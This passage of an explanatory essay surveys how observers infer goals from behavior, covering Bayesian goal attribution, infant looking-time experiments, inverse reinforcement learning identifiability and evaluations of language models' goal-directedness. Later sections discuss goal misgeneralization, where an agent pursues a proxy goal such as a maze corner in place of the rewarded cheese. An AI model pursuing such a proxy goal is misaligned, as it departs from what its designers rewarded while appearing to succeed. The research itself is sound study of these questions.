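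One of their paths heads for a balloon but turns away to another before reaching it. With a fixed goal, the agent mixture gives this path a log probability of −92.1, far lower than the devices' −64.5. When they allow the goal to change along the way, the log probability rises to −30.3, and they again classify the object as an agent. They set the probability of a change at step t in advance, at 1/(t + 1), so allowing changes is not just an excuse for a poor fit. An account that needs many changes loses probability at each one. It also predicts less about where the object will go next, since any of the other balloons might become the goal.

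### Where to put the blame for a failed prediction

If the robot had taken the old corridor in four of the five runs, the results would favor the exit over the charger by 729 to 1. But someone who still thinks the robot seeks the charger can say that it didn't know about the move, couldn't plan the new route, or made four mistakes. A goal attribution is always a group of hypotheses, and the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests such a group together, so a wrong prediction doesn't show which hypothesis is false.

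The appeal to mistakes is the easiest to abuse. If the observer may choose the error rate after seeing the results, she can claim that the robot seeks the charger and fails 80 percent of the time. The five results then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.082, which is higher than the 0.066 they have if the robot seeks the exit with the error rate of 0.1 she fixed beforehand.

Orseau and colleagues avoid picking the best error rate by averaging over all rates from 0 to 1. In the robot's choice between two corridors, that average would leave charger and exit tied, because a seeker that nearly always fails counts as much as one that nearly always succeeds. Averaging only over rates below one half favors the exit by about 8 to 1. (MEG has a similar feature. It permits negative values of β, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it.)

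An observer who judges goals by their scores can also reject the right one if she models the agent's errors wrongly. In another experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent pursued the grid's true reward but made random moves at a rate of 0.1. The true reward scored 2.4, while a utility function fitted by the search scored about 26. This is probably because the score assumes a soft-optimal agent, which rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move next to the grid's cliff as anywhere else.

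Even when an agent's goal is known and it plans perfectly, different beliefs can explain different choices in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its usual patients. It must then treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two causal models that fit everything the AI has seen. In one, treatment A helps 80 percent of the new patients and treatment B helps 20 percent, while in the other, A helps 40 percent and B helps 80 percent. An AI that wants its patients to recover might choose either treatment, depending on which model it has learned, so neither choice would count as evidence against its having that goal.

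Experience in more environments narrows the range of models that such an AI could have. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't rule out any decision if the AI knows that part of its environment has changed without knowing how. A test of goals should therefore include evidence that the system has registered the change. Before the first run, the observer could let the robot drive past the charger's new location and check that its sensors detect the charger there.

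The planner can be checked separately too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. In a separate task, they recorded how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was all it had to do. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it used this skill fully. Their score is

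(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of measured skill − random result).

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. If a model is skilled enough to build 17 cm towers but builds 16.5 cm ones, it scores 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best can still score 1. Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 fell short on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. The models had shown that they could do better, so a lack of measuring skill doesn't explain those towers well. The score doesn't identify what else went wrong, though, since a model that wanted to finish quickly would also take too few measurements.

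Measuring beliefs is harder, because it usually means looking inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model with 20 billion parameters steer through grids toward a goal square. They trained a second, small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the wrong moves came from false beliefs about the grid.

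That figure needs a comparison, because even an inaccurate map unrelated to the model would make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the reconstructed maps also predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids did, with 82.5 percent of moves optimal on the maps and about 87 percent on the grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred picture to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps did better than the real grids, but allowing more possible beliefs makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the model believes.

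A stronger check is to change the supposed belief and see whether the behavior changes accordingly. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers of the network at once. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect, so the map may be readable there without guiding the next move.

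## How infants are tested for attributing goals: changing the obstacle

Developmental psychologists use a change much like the moved charger to test whether a baby treats a moving figure as goal-directed. They invent the figure, choose what it will do after the change, and measure which outcome surprises the baby. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They argued that an infant who interprets behavior by its goal should be able to form an expectation about the most rational thing the agent could do to reach that goal in a new situation. Shah later used nearly the same criterion to decide whether an agent is itself goal-directed.

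### The jumping circle

Twelve-month-old infants watched a computer animation in which a small circle approached a large one, jumped over a rectangle between them, and touched the large circle. The animation repeated until the infant had largely lost interest, which psychologists call *habituation*. After that, a baby tends to look longer at an event that violates its expectations. In a recent version of the test, described in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, each trial ended when the baby looked away for two seconds in a row or had looked for 60 seconds.

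The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed each infant two events. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

An infant who had learned only how the circle moves should expect the jump and look longer at the straight path. An infant who thought the circle was trying to reach the large one should expect the straight path, even though the infant had never seen it, because nothing is in the way any more. Gergely reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that the infants looked significantly longer at the jump, and that the straight path did not revive their interest at all.

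A control group saw the same jump and the same two test events, but for them the rectangle had stood behind the small circle from the start, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally long at both events.

| What infants might have picked up | Rectangle in the way | Rectangle behind the small circle |
|---|---|---|
| The circle moves by jumping | Look longer at the straight path | Look longer at the straight path |
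| Nothing, but they like watching jumps | Look longer at the jump | Look longer at the jump |
| The circle takes the best route to the large circle | Look longer at the jump | No expectation, since it never took the best route |
| *What the infants did* | *Looked longer at the jump* | *Looked about equally at both* |

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds. Six-month-olds who watched these animations did not show it.

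The control group doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. It had already seen a jump over empty space, while the first group had only seen a jump over a rectangle. The first group might therefore have looked longer at the jump merely because they noticed that the rectangle was missing. But this explanation must still account for why the straight path, which was new to both groups, didn't revive the first group's interest.

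These results are evidence about the babies, since the small circle is a drawing and the experimenters chose whether to show it jumping or going straight. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, mention a case in which the figure's behavior is evidence about the figure itself. A rat that has learned to get through a flooded maze by swimming will run through it once the water is gone. An infant wouldn't find this surprising, they write, but it was a serious problem for behaviorists who thought the rat had learned a set of movements. The infant's lack of surprise would only be evidence about how the infant interprets the rat.

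### The teleological stance

The term *intentional stance* in the title of the 1995 paper comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance toward something means predicting its behavior by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Two of the experimenters, Gergely and Csibra, accepted in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (1997) that this label might mislead people, and called the infant's version the *teleological stance*.

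According to Gergely and Csibra's principle of rational action, an infant treats an end state as an action's goal only if the action looks like the most efficient available way to bring it about under the physical constraints of the scene. Jumping is an efficient way to reach the large circle if a rectangle is in the way, but not if the rectangle is somewhere else. They therefore predicted that the control group would form no particular expectation.

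An infant can take the stance without thinking about the circle's mind. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate this with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire. An infant who uses the first kind of explanation can assume the obstacles are where the infant sees them, without considering what the agent believes. This fails when the agent is mistaken or pretending. Csibra and Gergely admit that their evidence doesn't rule out that infants attribute desires.

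If infants use the efficiency principle, they should be able to infer the action, the goal or the constraints from the other two. In the jumping experiment, infants saw the goal and the constraints and had to work out the action. Two more experiments, with 12-month-olds, tested the other inferences.

In one experiment, a large ball followed a small ball that went through a narrow gap. The large ball was too big to fit, so it went around the barriers, and both balls left the screen. The infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. The experimenters then showed them what happened off-screen, where the small ball stopped. Infants looked longer if the large ball rolled past the small ball than if it came up and touched it. Other infants instead saw the gap widened, and they looked longer if the large ball still went around the barriers than if it went through the gap. Csibra reports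 that Wagner and Carey replicated this finding in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*.

In the other experiment, the infants saw a circle jump and touch its target, but a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the screen lifted, they looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it. They had apparently inferred an obstacle from the jump.

Efficiency seldom identifies a single goal, though. Michael and Christensen (2016) point out in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* that one action can have many outcomes. Someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if the water is off, and to turn it off or adjust it if the water is running. The small circle's jump is as efficient for reaching that spot on the screen as it is for touching the large circle. With either goal, the circle should take a straight path once the rectangle is gone,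 so the infants' looking times don't show which goal they attributed.

### Swapping the toys

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment tested whether infants connect a reaching hand with the object it grasps or with the object's location. Infants as young as six months watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they were habituated. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new location or for the other toy in the old location. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, as if they had connected the hand with the first toy rather than with its location.

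Her change doesn't affect the constraints on the reach. Nothing blocks the hand before or after the swap, so the infants don't need to work out how its movement should adapt to an obstacle. Csibra objects that they may only be distinguishing one end state from another, without understanding that the hand moved *in order to* get the toy. Gergely and Csibra objected similarly to a test in which a ball's target moves, because infants who had merely learned to associate the ball with its target would be surprised to see them apart. They added that the opposite result could also be interpreted as goal attribution, since one could say that the infants took the original location to be the goal.

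That last point is a problem if the question is whether infants attribute any goal at all. But if we already have reason to think they do, the same point makes the swap useful, because the two results then favor different goals.

Woodward and Jessica Sommerville later combined swapping the toys with a physical constraint. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand went to the old box, which now held the other toy. In the control condition, the toys had stood in front of the boxes, so opening a box didn't help the hand reach a toy. These infants showed no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch. The hand made the same sequence of movements in both conditions, so a simple association between hand and toy doesn't easily explain the difference.

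### Younger infants and the cost of an action

The animation may be why six-month-olds failed to respond to the jumping circle. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) tested 60 infants of that age across three experiments and found that the infants' responses to a new, curved path depended on how efficient it was.

Four-month-olds seem to need more cues than six-month-olds. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* measured pupil widening and found that infants reacted to irrational actions, such as bringing food to the back of someone's hand, only when the scene included a barrier. In earlier work, six-month-olds had reacted without one. The paper leaves open whether infants are born expecting people to act efficiently or learn this by watching them.

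Practice in performing the action is a less likely source of infants' goal attributions. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) ran five experiments with 152 three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for objects. They concluded that infants of this age already understand that people reach for an object to make something happen to it. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) notes that infants also treat climbing a hill or jumping a barrier as goal-directed months or years before they can do either.

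Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants use the effort an agent makes to reach a goal to infer how much the agent values it. In the conference version, *What's worth the effort*, ten-month-olds watched an agent approach two objects equally often, although one was harder to reach. The infants inferred that the agent preferred that object, which they could not have worked out from the number of approaches. Their judgments also carried over between longer paths and steeper slopes, which suggests that they were responding to something like effort rather than to one visible feature of the movement.

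### Does efficiency matter, or only the goal?

The Premacks agreed that infants in the 1995 experiment attributed a goal, but denied that this involved rationality. They argued that infants attribute goals based on cues such as consistent movement in one direction, a target, and unusually frequent or intense motion, and that infants also expect a goal-directed object to have the motor competence to adjust when its target moves or a barrier disappears. The Premacks regarded taking the shortest path as evidence of that competence.

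Gergely and Csibra replied that the small circle followed the same trajectory to the same target in both groups. If these cues were enough, the control group should also have attributed a goal and looked longer at the jump. The Premacks regarded it as an open empirical question which trajectories make infants attribute a goal. Gergely and Csibra also argued that adding an expectation of "appropriate" adjustment to the cues reintroduces rationality under another name. That seems right, and if so, much of the dispute is about the word "rationality". Gergely and Csibra's opponents used it in a broader sense that includes an adult's preferences and handling of probabilities.

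The Premacks also objected that if only rational things can have goals, there can be no irrational agents. Gergely and Csibra answered that infants judge the rationality of an action, not of the agent. If we see someone stumble, we stop looking for a goal behind that movement, but we don't conclude that the person is irrational.

The Premacks suggested that babies may be sensitive to whether a movement looks natural, which is more testable than other parts of the disagreement. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes an experiment in which six- to eight-month-olds saw one reach that needlessly moved other objects out of the way, and another in which the arm bent around an object as no real arm could. They looked longer at the reach that needlessly moved objects. At least in that experiment, efficiency seems to have mattered more to them than whether a body could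 move that way.

Gergely credits the psychologist Paul Harris with a narrower objection. In the jumping experiment, the efficient route was also the shortest, so infants might just expect things to take the shortest path. To test this, the researchers showed 12-month-olds a rectangle that crawled through a gap in a wall to reach a circle. The gap was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through. In the test, the wall had a narrow gap on the straight path to the circle and a wide one farther away. Infants who had seen the rectangle squeeze only when it had no other route looked longer when it squeezed through the narrow gap than when it went around through the wide one. They apparently expected it to save effort, even if it had to travel farther.

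A control group had seen the rectangle squeeze through the gap when it could have gone around the wall. These infants looked longer at the easy detour. Gergely suggests that they either thought this rectangle liked squeezing or short paths, or assumed it had some good reason they couldn't see. Neither explanation follows from the efficiency principle alone. In the 1995 control group, a pointless jump was supposed to leave infants with no expectation, but here infants who saw an apparently inefficient action expected more of the same. The cases differ in that the squeeze was at least the shortest route. Still, one can excuse any inefficient action by assuming a hidden reason, as with the delivery driver's wrong turns.

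### Judging an outcome and anticipating it

Looking times measure an infant's reaction to something that has already happened. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* calls them a post-hoc measure and reports that their results can differ from those of predictive gaze, which is where an infant looks before the action is complete. Infants might recognize that a jump over nothing is odd without having expected a straight path beforehand.

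Evidence from predictive gaze is weaker. A 2012 study reported that after two objects swapped places, 11-month-olds looked ahead to the object a hand had previously grasped. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, repeated the experiment in several laboratories and could not reproduce the finding. The infants anticipated that the hand would follow its old path.

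This study counts against the stronger claim that infants use goals to predict actions. It doesn't overturn the looking-time results of the jumping-circle experiment or Woodward's original one, because it didn't repeat either experiment. Those looking times could come from infants who judge each event as they see it. Such infants would still be judging events against a standard, since they treated the jump over nothing as stranger than the straight path.

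Imitation provides evidence that doesn't depend on where infants look. Gergely and others had 14-month-olds watch an adult light up a box by touching it with her forehead. 69 percent of the infants copied the forehead touch if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using both hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders. The infants seem to have taken into account that she couldn't use her hands and that they could use theirs. Gergely again suggests that so many copied her when her hands were free because they assumed she had a hidden reason for using her head. That explanation is as flexible as before, so the difference between the groups is better evidence, since automatic copying would not produce it.

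## Recovering a reward from behavior in several environments

Machine-learning researchers change an agent's environment, much as Woodward swapped the toys, to find out what the agent values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone writes a reward function and trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer who knows the environment watches the agent and tries to infer its reward function.

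Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any reward that fits an agent's behavior is good enough for imitating the agent in the same environment. To predict what the agent will do in a different environment, an observer may need the reward it actually has.

### Why one environment is not enough

An agent that always takes its best action reveals very little about its reward. A constant reward fits whatever the agent does, because it makes every action equally good. A reward designed to match the agent's actions, like the twitching robot's utility function, also fits.

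A soft-optimal agent reveals more, since the frequency of each action shows how good that action is for the agent. But Cao and colleagues prove that even an observer who knows these frequencies exactly is left with a whole family of rewards that fit them:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes that action, and log is the natural logarithm. λ measures how random the agent is, and equals 1/β in the earlier notation. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, for each step it has to wait. The value v(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward, including this model's bonus for varying actions. The next state is s′, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the states the action may lead to.

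The observer can choose any numbers for v, and the formula will give her a reward that produces exactly the behavior she saw. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the remaining 100 are the values in v, one for each state.

Suppose a mouse at a fork can turn left to cheese or right to seeds, and then stays where it ends up. With λ = 1, it turns left 88 percent of the time, so the log-odds of turning left, ln(0.88/0.12), are about 2. Let A be the extra reward it gets from turning left rather than right, and let B be the extra value, after discounting, of ending up with the cheese rather than the seeds. The observer learns only that A + B is about 2. The mouse may like the cheese, or turning left, or both, and she can't find out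 which by watching more trips through the same maze.

She then swaps the cheese and the seeds. Turning left now means giving up the cheese, so the log-odds become A − B.

| Log-odds of turning left after the swap | A (turning left) | B (the cheese) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | 2 | 0 |

A mouse that hasn't noticed the swap would also behave as in the last row, so she needs to check that it noticed, as with the robot and its moved charger.

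Once she has A and B, she can predict behavior in a third maze. Suppose turning left now leads to the cheese 70 percent of the time and to the seeds 30 percent of the time, and turning right does the reverse. The log-odds of turning left are then A + 0.4B. A mouse that cares only about the food should turn left 69 percent of the time, whereas one that only likes turning left should do so 88 percent of the time. She could not have chosen between these predictions from the original maze alone.

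She could also have avoided the swap by assuming that the mouse cares only about where it is, not how it gets there. That sets A to zero, so B must be 2. Cao and colleagues show that if the outcome of each action is certain and some reward of this kind fits the behavior, one environment is enough to find the reward, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. But in the mouse's case, the assumption replaces the evidence from the second maze, and she will be wrong if the mouse does like turning left.

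### How many experiments it takes

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how quickly an observer could infer an agent's reward if she could build any environment from a fixed set of states. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its rewards depend only on states, and that the observer can see what it would do in every state.

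Some ambiguity remains however many environments an experimenter builds. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its behavior in any environment. Amin and Singh regard this as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. They also set aside the agent whose reward is the same in every state, since it could do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real preference would do.

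The method starts by finding the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so with 100 states she needs seven experiments to find the best state and another seven to find the worst.

In each remaining state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the worst state or the best. She makes the worst state more likely if the agent gambles and less likely if it stays. She can do this in all the states at once. Each round halves the range of possible odds, so seven rounds are enough to find every state's reward to within 1 percent of the difference between worst and best. That makes 21 experiments in all. In general, the number grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of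 states and ε is the error she will accept.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who brings the same underlying reward function to many tasks. Each task adds its own reward, which the observer knows. For instance, a driver always cares about courtesy and sometimes also has to park. Amin et al. show that two underlying reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. The scale is no longer arbitrary because the task rewards come in known units. An observer who has found the reward up to a constant therefore knows enough about it to predict optimal behavior in new tasks. If she can choose the tasks, she can find it by raising or lowering the task reward for a state until the person changes their mind about going there.

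If someone else chooses the tasks, she may never find the reward, because they could show her the same task over and over. But she could then predict the person's behavior by repeating what they did the first time. Amin and colleagues build on this observation with a method that tracks the region of rewards that are still possible and proposes the behavior that would be best for the reward at the region's center. Whenever the proposal is worse than the person's own behavior by more than ε, the person demonstrates what they would have done, which rules out part of the region. The number of such mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), however many tasks there are. So she can eventually do well on almost every task without knowing which reward is right.

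### What two environments reveal

Outside a simulation, nobody can build a maze in which one step takes a mouse from any square to any other. Cao and colleagues therefore ask what an observer can learn from two given environments. Their agent is soft-optimal and has the same reward in both. The reward may depend on actions as well as states. They assume the observer knows λ, the dynamics, the discount factors and the agent's exact policy in each environment. If the two environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant.

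The precise requirement comes from the formula above, where changing the values v changes the reward that fits by an amount that depends on the environment's dynamics and discount factor. A pair of environments is *value-distinguishing* if a change of values in one can have the same effect on the reward as a change of values in the other only if at least one of the changes just adds a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. For each action a, let T¹ₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in the first environment, and T²ₐ the same table for the second. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The observer writes the block

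[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for every action and stacks the blocks into one tall matrix. With n states, the matrix has 2n columns, one for each state's value in each environment. She can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means that 2n − 1 of its columns are independent. The one missing from the full 2n corresponds to the constant. She can compute this before watching the agent at all, so she can find out in advance whether a planned experiment could succeed.

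The condition is often easy to meet in simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 runs. In a grid of 100 squares, where an action sometimes moved the agent to a random neighboring square instead, changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough. Giving the agent a different discount factor in the same grid also worked.

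The possibility that no reward fits is useful for testing a goal attribution. In a single environment, the formula always gives a reward for which the agent is soft-optimal, whatever the agent does. But with 100 states and four actions, one environment leaves 100 numbers undetermined, and a second adds 300 constraints. If the agent's behavior in the second environment doesn't come from the same reward, it will almost certainly contradict every reward that fitted the first. The mouse's two mazes are too simple to produce such a contradiction, because some A and B will fit any two log-odds. Only a third maze could show that the whole account is wrong.

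The mouse's mazes also fail the rank condition. Because the mouse never returns to the fork, the observer could add the same number to the rewards for both turns without affecting its choice. This doesn't affect her prediction for the 70–30 maze, but it would matter in a maze where the mouse could stay at the fork. The general rule, from Rolland and colleagues, is that behavior in two environments determines behavior in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would not narrow the possible rewards further.

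This weaker condition can hold even when no number of environments would reveal the full reward, which is the case whenever part of the environment changes on its own, like the weather. An agent may enjoy a north wind, but if it can't influence the wind, its behavior will never show this. In a simulated grid with wind, observing agents under four wind patterns gave enough information to predict behavior under any other. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the matrix had rank 552, while full recovery needed 799. Rewards that fitted the firm's behavior under two mild levels of economic volatility (0.02 and 0.04) still predicted its behavior correctly at a level of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

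These results all assume that the reward for an action doesn't depend on the state that follows it. If it did, some different rewards would produce the same behavior in every environment.

### Choosing informative environments

An observer who can't build every environment can still choose well among the ones she can. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, may also be worth something to the agent, but it has no reason to stop there in this maze. The observer then moves the walls and finds that the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. With a discount factor of 0.8, choosing y at four steps over x at 11 would mean that y is worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21 percent.

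They automated this kind of choice for a grid of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Before each round, a program compared ten random layouts of walls and picked the one that would rule out the most candidate rewards in the worst case. After 25 rounds, the largest error for any square averaged about 0.27. Picking layouts at random left an error of about 0.97, and the smallest error from a single maze was above 5.

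Ruling out as many rewards as possible can be wasteful, because some rewards differ only in ways that would never affect behavior. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) instead look for the environment where uncertainty about the reward would make the observer lose the most reward. For each candidate environment, they find the policy that would lose the least on average, compared with the best possible policy, given the rewards the observer still thinks possible. They then choose the environment where this policy loses the most. An impossible maze scores close to zero, since no policy can do well in it whatever the reward is.

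In one of their experiments, an expert moved through mazes with three goals and several patches of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the observer never learned about the other two. With mazes chosen by their method, the observer found all three goals and most of the lava within three rounds. With random mazes, the observer also failed to find all the goals, partly because some of the mazes were impossible to solve.

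Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested whether learned rewards still worked under new dynamics. They varied the walls of another maze and the bodies and gravity of three simulated robots. After learning a reward from 50 demonstrations, they trained a new agent on it in each of ten environments where they had never observed the expert. The table gives these agents' average score on the true reward, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is the expert's performance. The last row is for a program that learned to copy the expert's actions in one environment.

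| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

For all three robots, rewards learned in several environments transferred better than rewards learned in one. Choosing the environments carefully clearly helped in the maze and may have helped for Swimmer, where scores varied a lot between runs, but it didn't help for the other two robots. Copying failed to transfer except for Swimmer, where it beat every learned reward. Its score of 130 there was better than the expert's, so the program wasn't doing what the expert would do, which means the scores in the table measure success rather than accurate prediction.

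### Where the guarantees fail

Two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose the observer, instead of swapping the cheese and the seeds, changes the maze so that each turn leads to its usual food 95 percent of the time and to the other food 5 percent of the time. The log-odds of turning left are now A + 0.9B, so she must estimate B from a difference of only 0.1B between the two mazes. If she misjudges one of the log-odds by 0.1, a typical error after a thousand choices, her estimate of B will be off by 1. After a full swap, the difference is 2B, and the same error would shift her estimate by only 0.05.

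Cao and colleagues make the same point about near-dependence in the equations. For cases where the observer also has to estimate the dynamics, Rolland and colleagues give a minimum margin by which the estimated matrix must pass the rank test before she can trust the result.

A wrong assumption about the planner is harder to detect. Suppose the mouse cares only about the food, so that B = 2, and its discount factor is 0.9. Because it will stay with the food permanently, it only has to like the cheese 0.22 more than the seeds on each step to produce this value of B. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.5 will conclude that the mouse likes the cheese 2 more on each step. Both accounts fit both mazes perfectly. But if someone moves the mouse to the same cage after one step with either food, the observer will expect it to choose the cheese 73 percent of the time, and it will actually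 choose the cheese about 55 percent of the time.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied this problem in agents that share a reward but discount the future differently. For example, doctors who all want a patient to recover may differ in how quickly they take the patient off a ventilator. In a small simulated task with two agents, for every pair of discount factors they tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both agents' behavior. About 40 percent of these rewards did badly on new tasks, so finding a unique reward doesn't show that it is the right one. With three agents, a reward could fit all the behavior only under the true discount factors, so in this case adding an agent ruled out the wrong ones.

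The inferred reward also depends on the noise model. If the swap makes the mouse less careful, so that λ doubles, a mouse that cares only about the food will have log-odds of −1 instead of −2. An observer who assumes that λ hasn't changed will calculate A = 0.5 and B = 1.5, and wrongly conclude that the mouse likes turning left.

The reward itself may also change with the situation. Log-odds of +2 after the swap could mean that the mouse likes turning left, or that it has come to prefer seeds. If the observer allows a new reward in each maze, she again has more unknowns than observations. Amin and colleagues let the reward vary between tasks only because they assume the observer knows the part that varies.

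Even an agent with a fixed reward and perfect knowledge of the maze can mislead her if it doesn't make mistakes the way a soft-optimal agent does. Suppose the mouse always tries to reach the cheese but turns the wrong way 12 percent of the time, regardless of the stakes. It will turn left 88 percent of the time in the original maze and 12 percent of the time after the swap, as a soft-optimal mouse with A = 0 and B = 2 would. In the 70–30 maze, she will expect it to turn left 69 percent of the time, but it will still turn left 88 percent of the time.

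Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the soft-optimal model, and show that their results extend to a wider class of noise models. The observer would still need to know which of these describes the agent. She could at least tell from the 70–30 maze that something was wrong, though a mouse that had started to like turning left would produce the same 88 percent.

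## Which changes of situation reveal a goal and which only reveal a lack of skill

An agent that does badly in a new environment may have a different goal from the one the observer attributed to it, or it may have that goal and be unable to achieve it. Suppose a mouse that has always reached its cheese fails after someone moves the cheese to a high shelf. If the mouse can't climb, its failure is no evidence about whether it wants cheese, because it would have failed either way.

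A change of situation is *diagnostic* if the rival goal attributions predict different actions, the system can still perceive and respond to what matters, and it is able to perform each predicted action. Putting the cheese on a shelf is not diagnostic because the mouse may be unable to reach it. Moving the cheese across the floor would be a better test, if the mouse can smell it there and has run that far before.

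*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines when a game level can distinguish a true goal, which the designer rewards, from a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behavior. A level distinguishes the two if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than a chosen amount, and fails to distinguish them if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, a mouse in a maze may want the cheese (the true goal) or the top left corner (the proxy). Moving the cheese out of the corner usually lets the level distinguish these goals, but not if the cheese is on the only path to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner will then get the cheese anyway.

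This definition compares perfect policies, so an observer still has to check what the actual agent can do. She can also look at where the agent goes when it misses the cheese. Suppose the maze has 20 dead ends, one of them the corner, and a lost mouse is equally likely to end up in any of them. Suppose also that a skilled mouse that wants the corner gets there 90 percent of the time. A single run that ends in the corner then favors the corner goal over a lack of skill by 18 to 1. A run that ends in any other dead end favors a lack of skill by 9.5 to 1.

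| Change | Example | What a failure usually points to |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the rewarded object away from what it was correlated with | The cheese is no longer in the corner | Goal, if the system competently goes somewhere else |
| Changing what actions do | A robot's steering works in reverse | Skill, until the system has had a chance to learn the new controls |
| Changing the rules | Three in a row now loses | Goal, if the system knows the new rule and can plan with it |
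| Changing appearance | The cheese is now blue | Either, since the system may not want blue cheese or may not recognize it |
| Adding noise | A fifth of the robot's moves are random | Skill |
| Lengthening the task | The maze is four times as large | Skill, or a goal too weak to be worth the effort |

Some changes are useful as controls because they affect neither the goal nor the difficulty. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model did about equally well when they rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A model that relied on a habit of moving in one direction would have done worse after those changes. Their model did make more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, as one would expect if its skill was limited.

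### The coin at the end of the level

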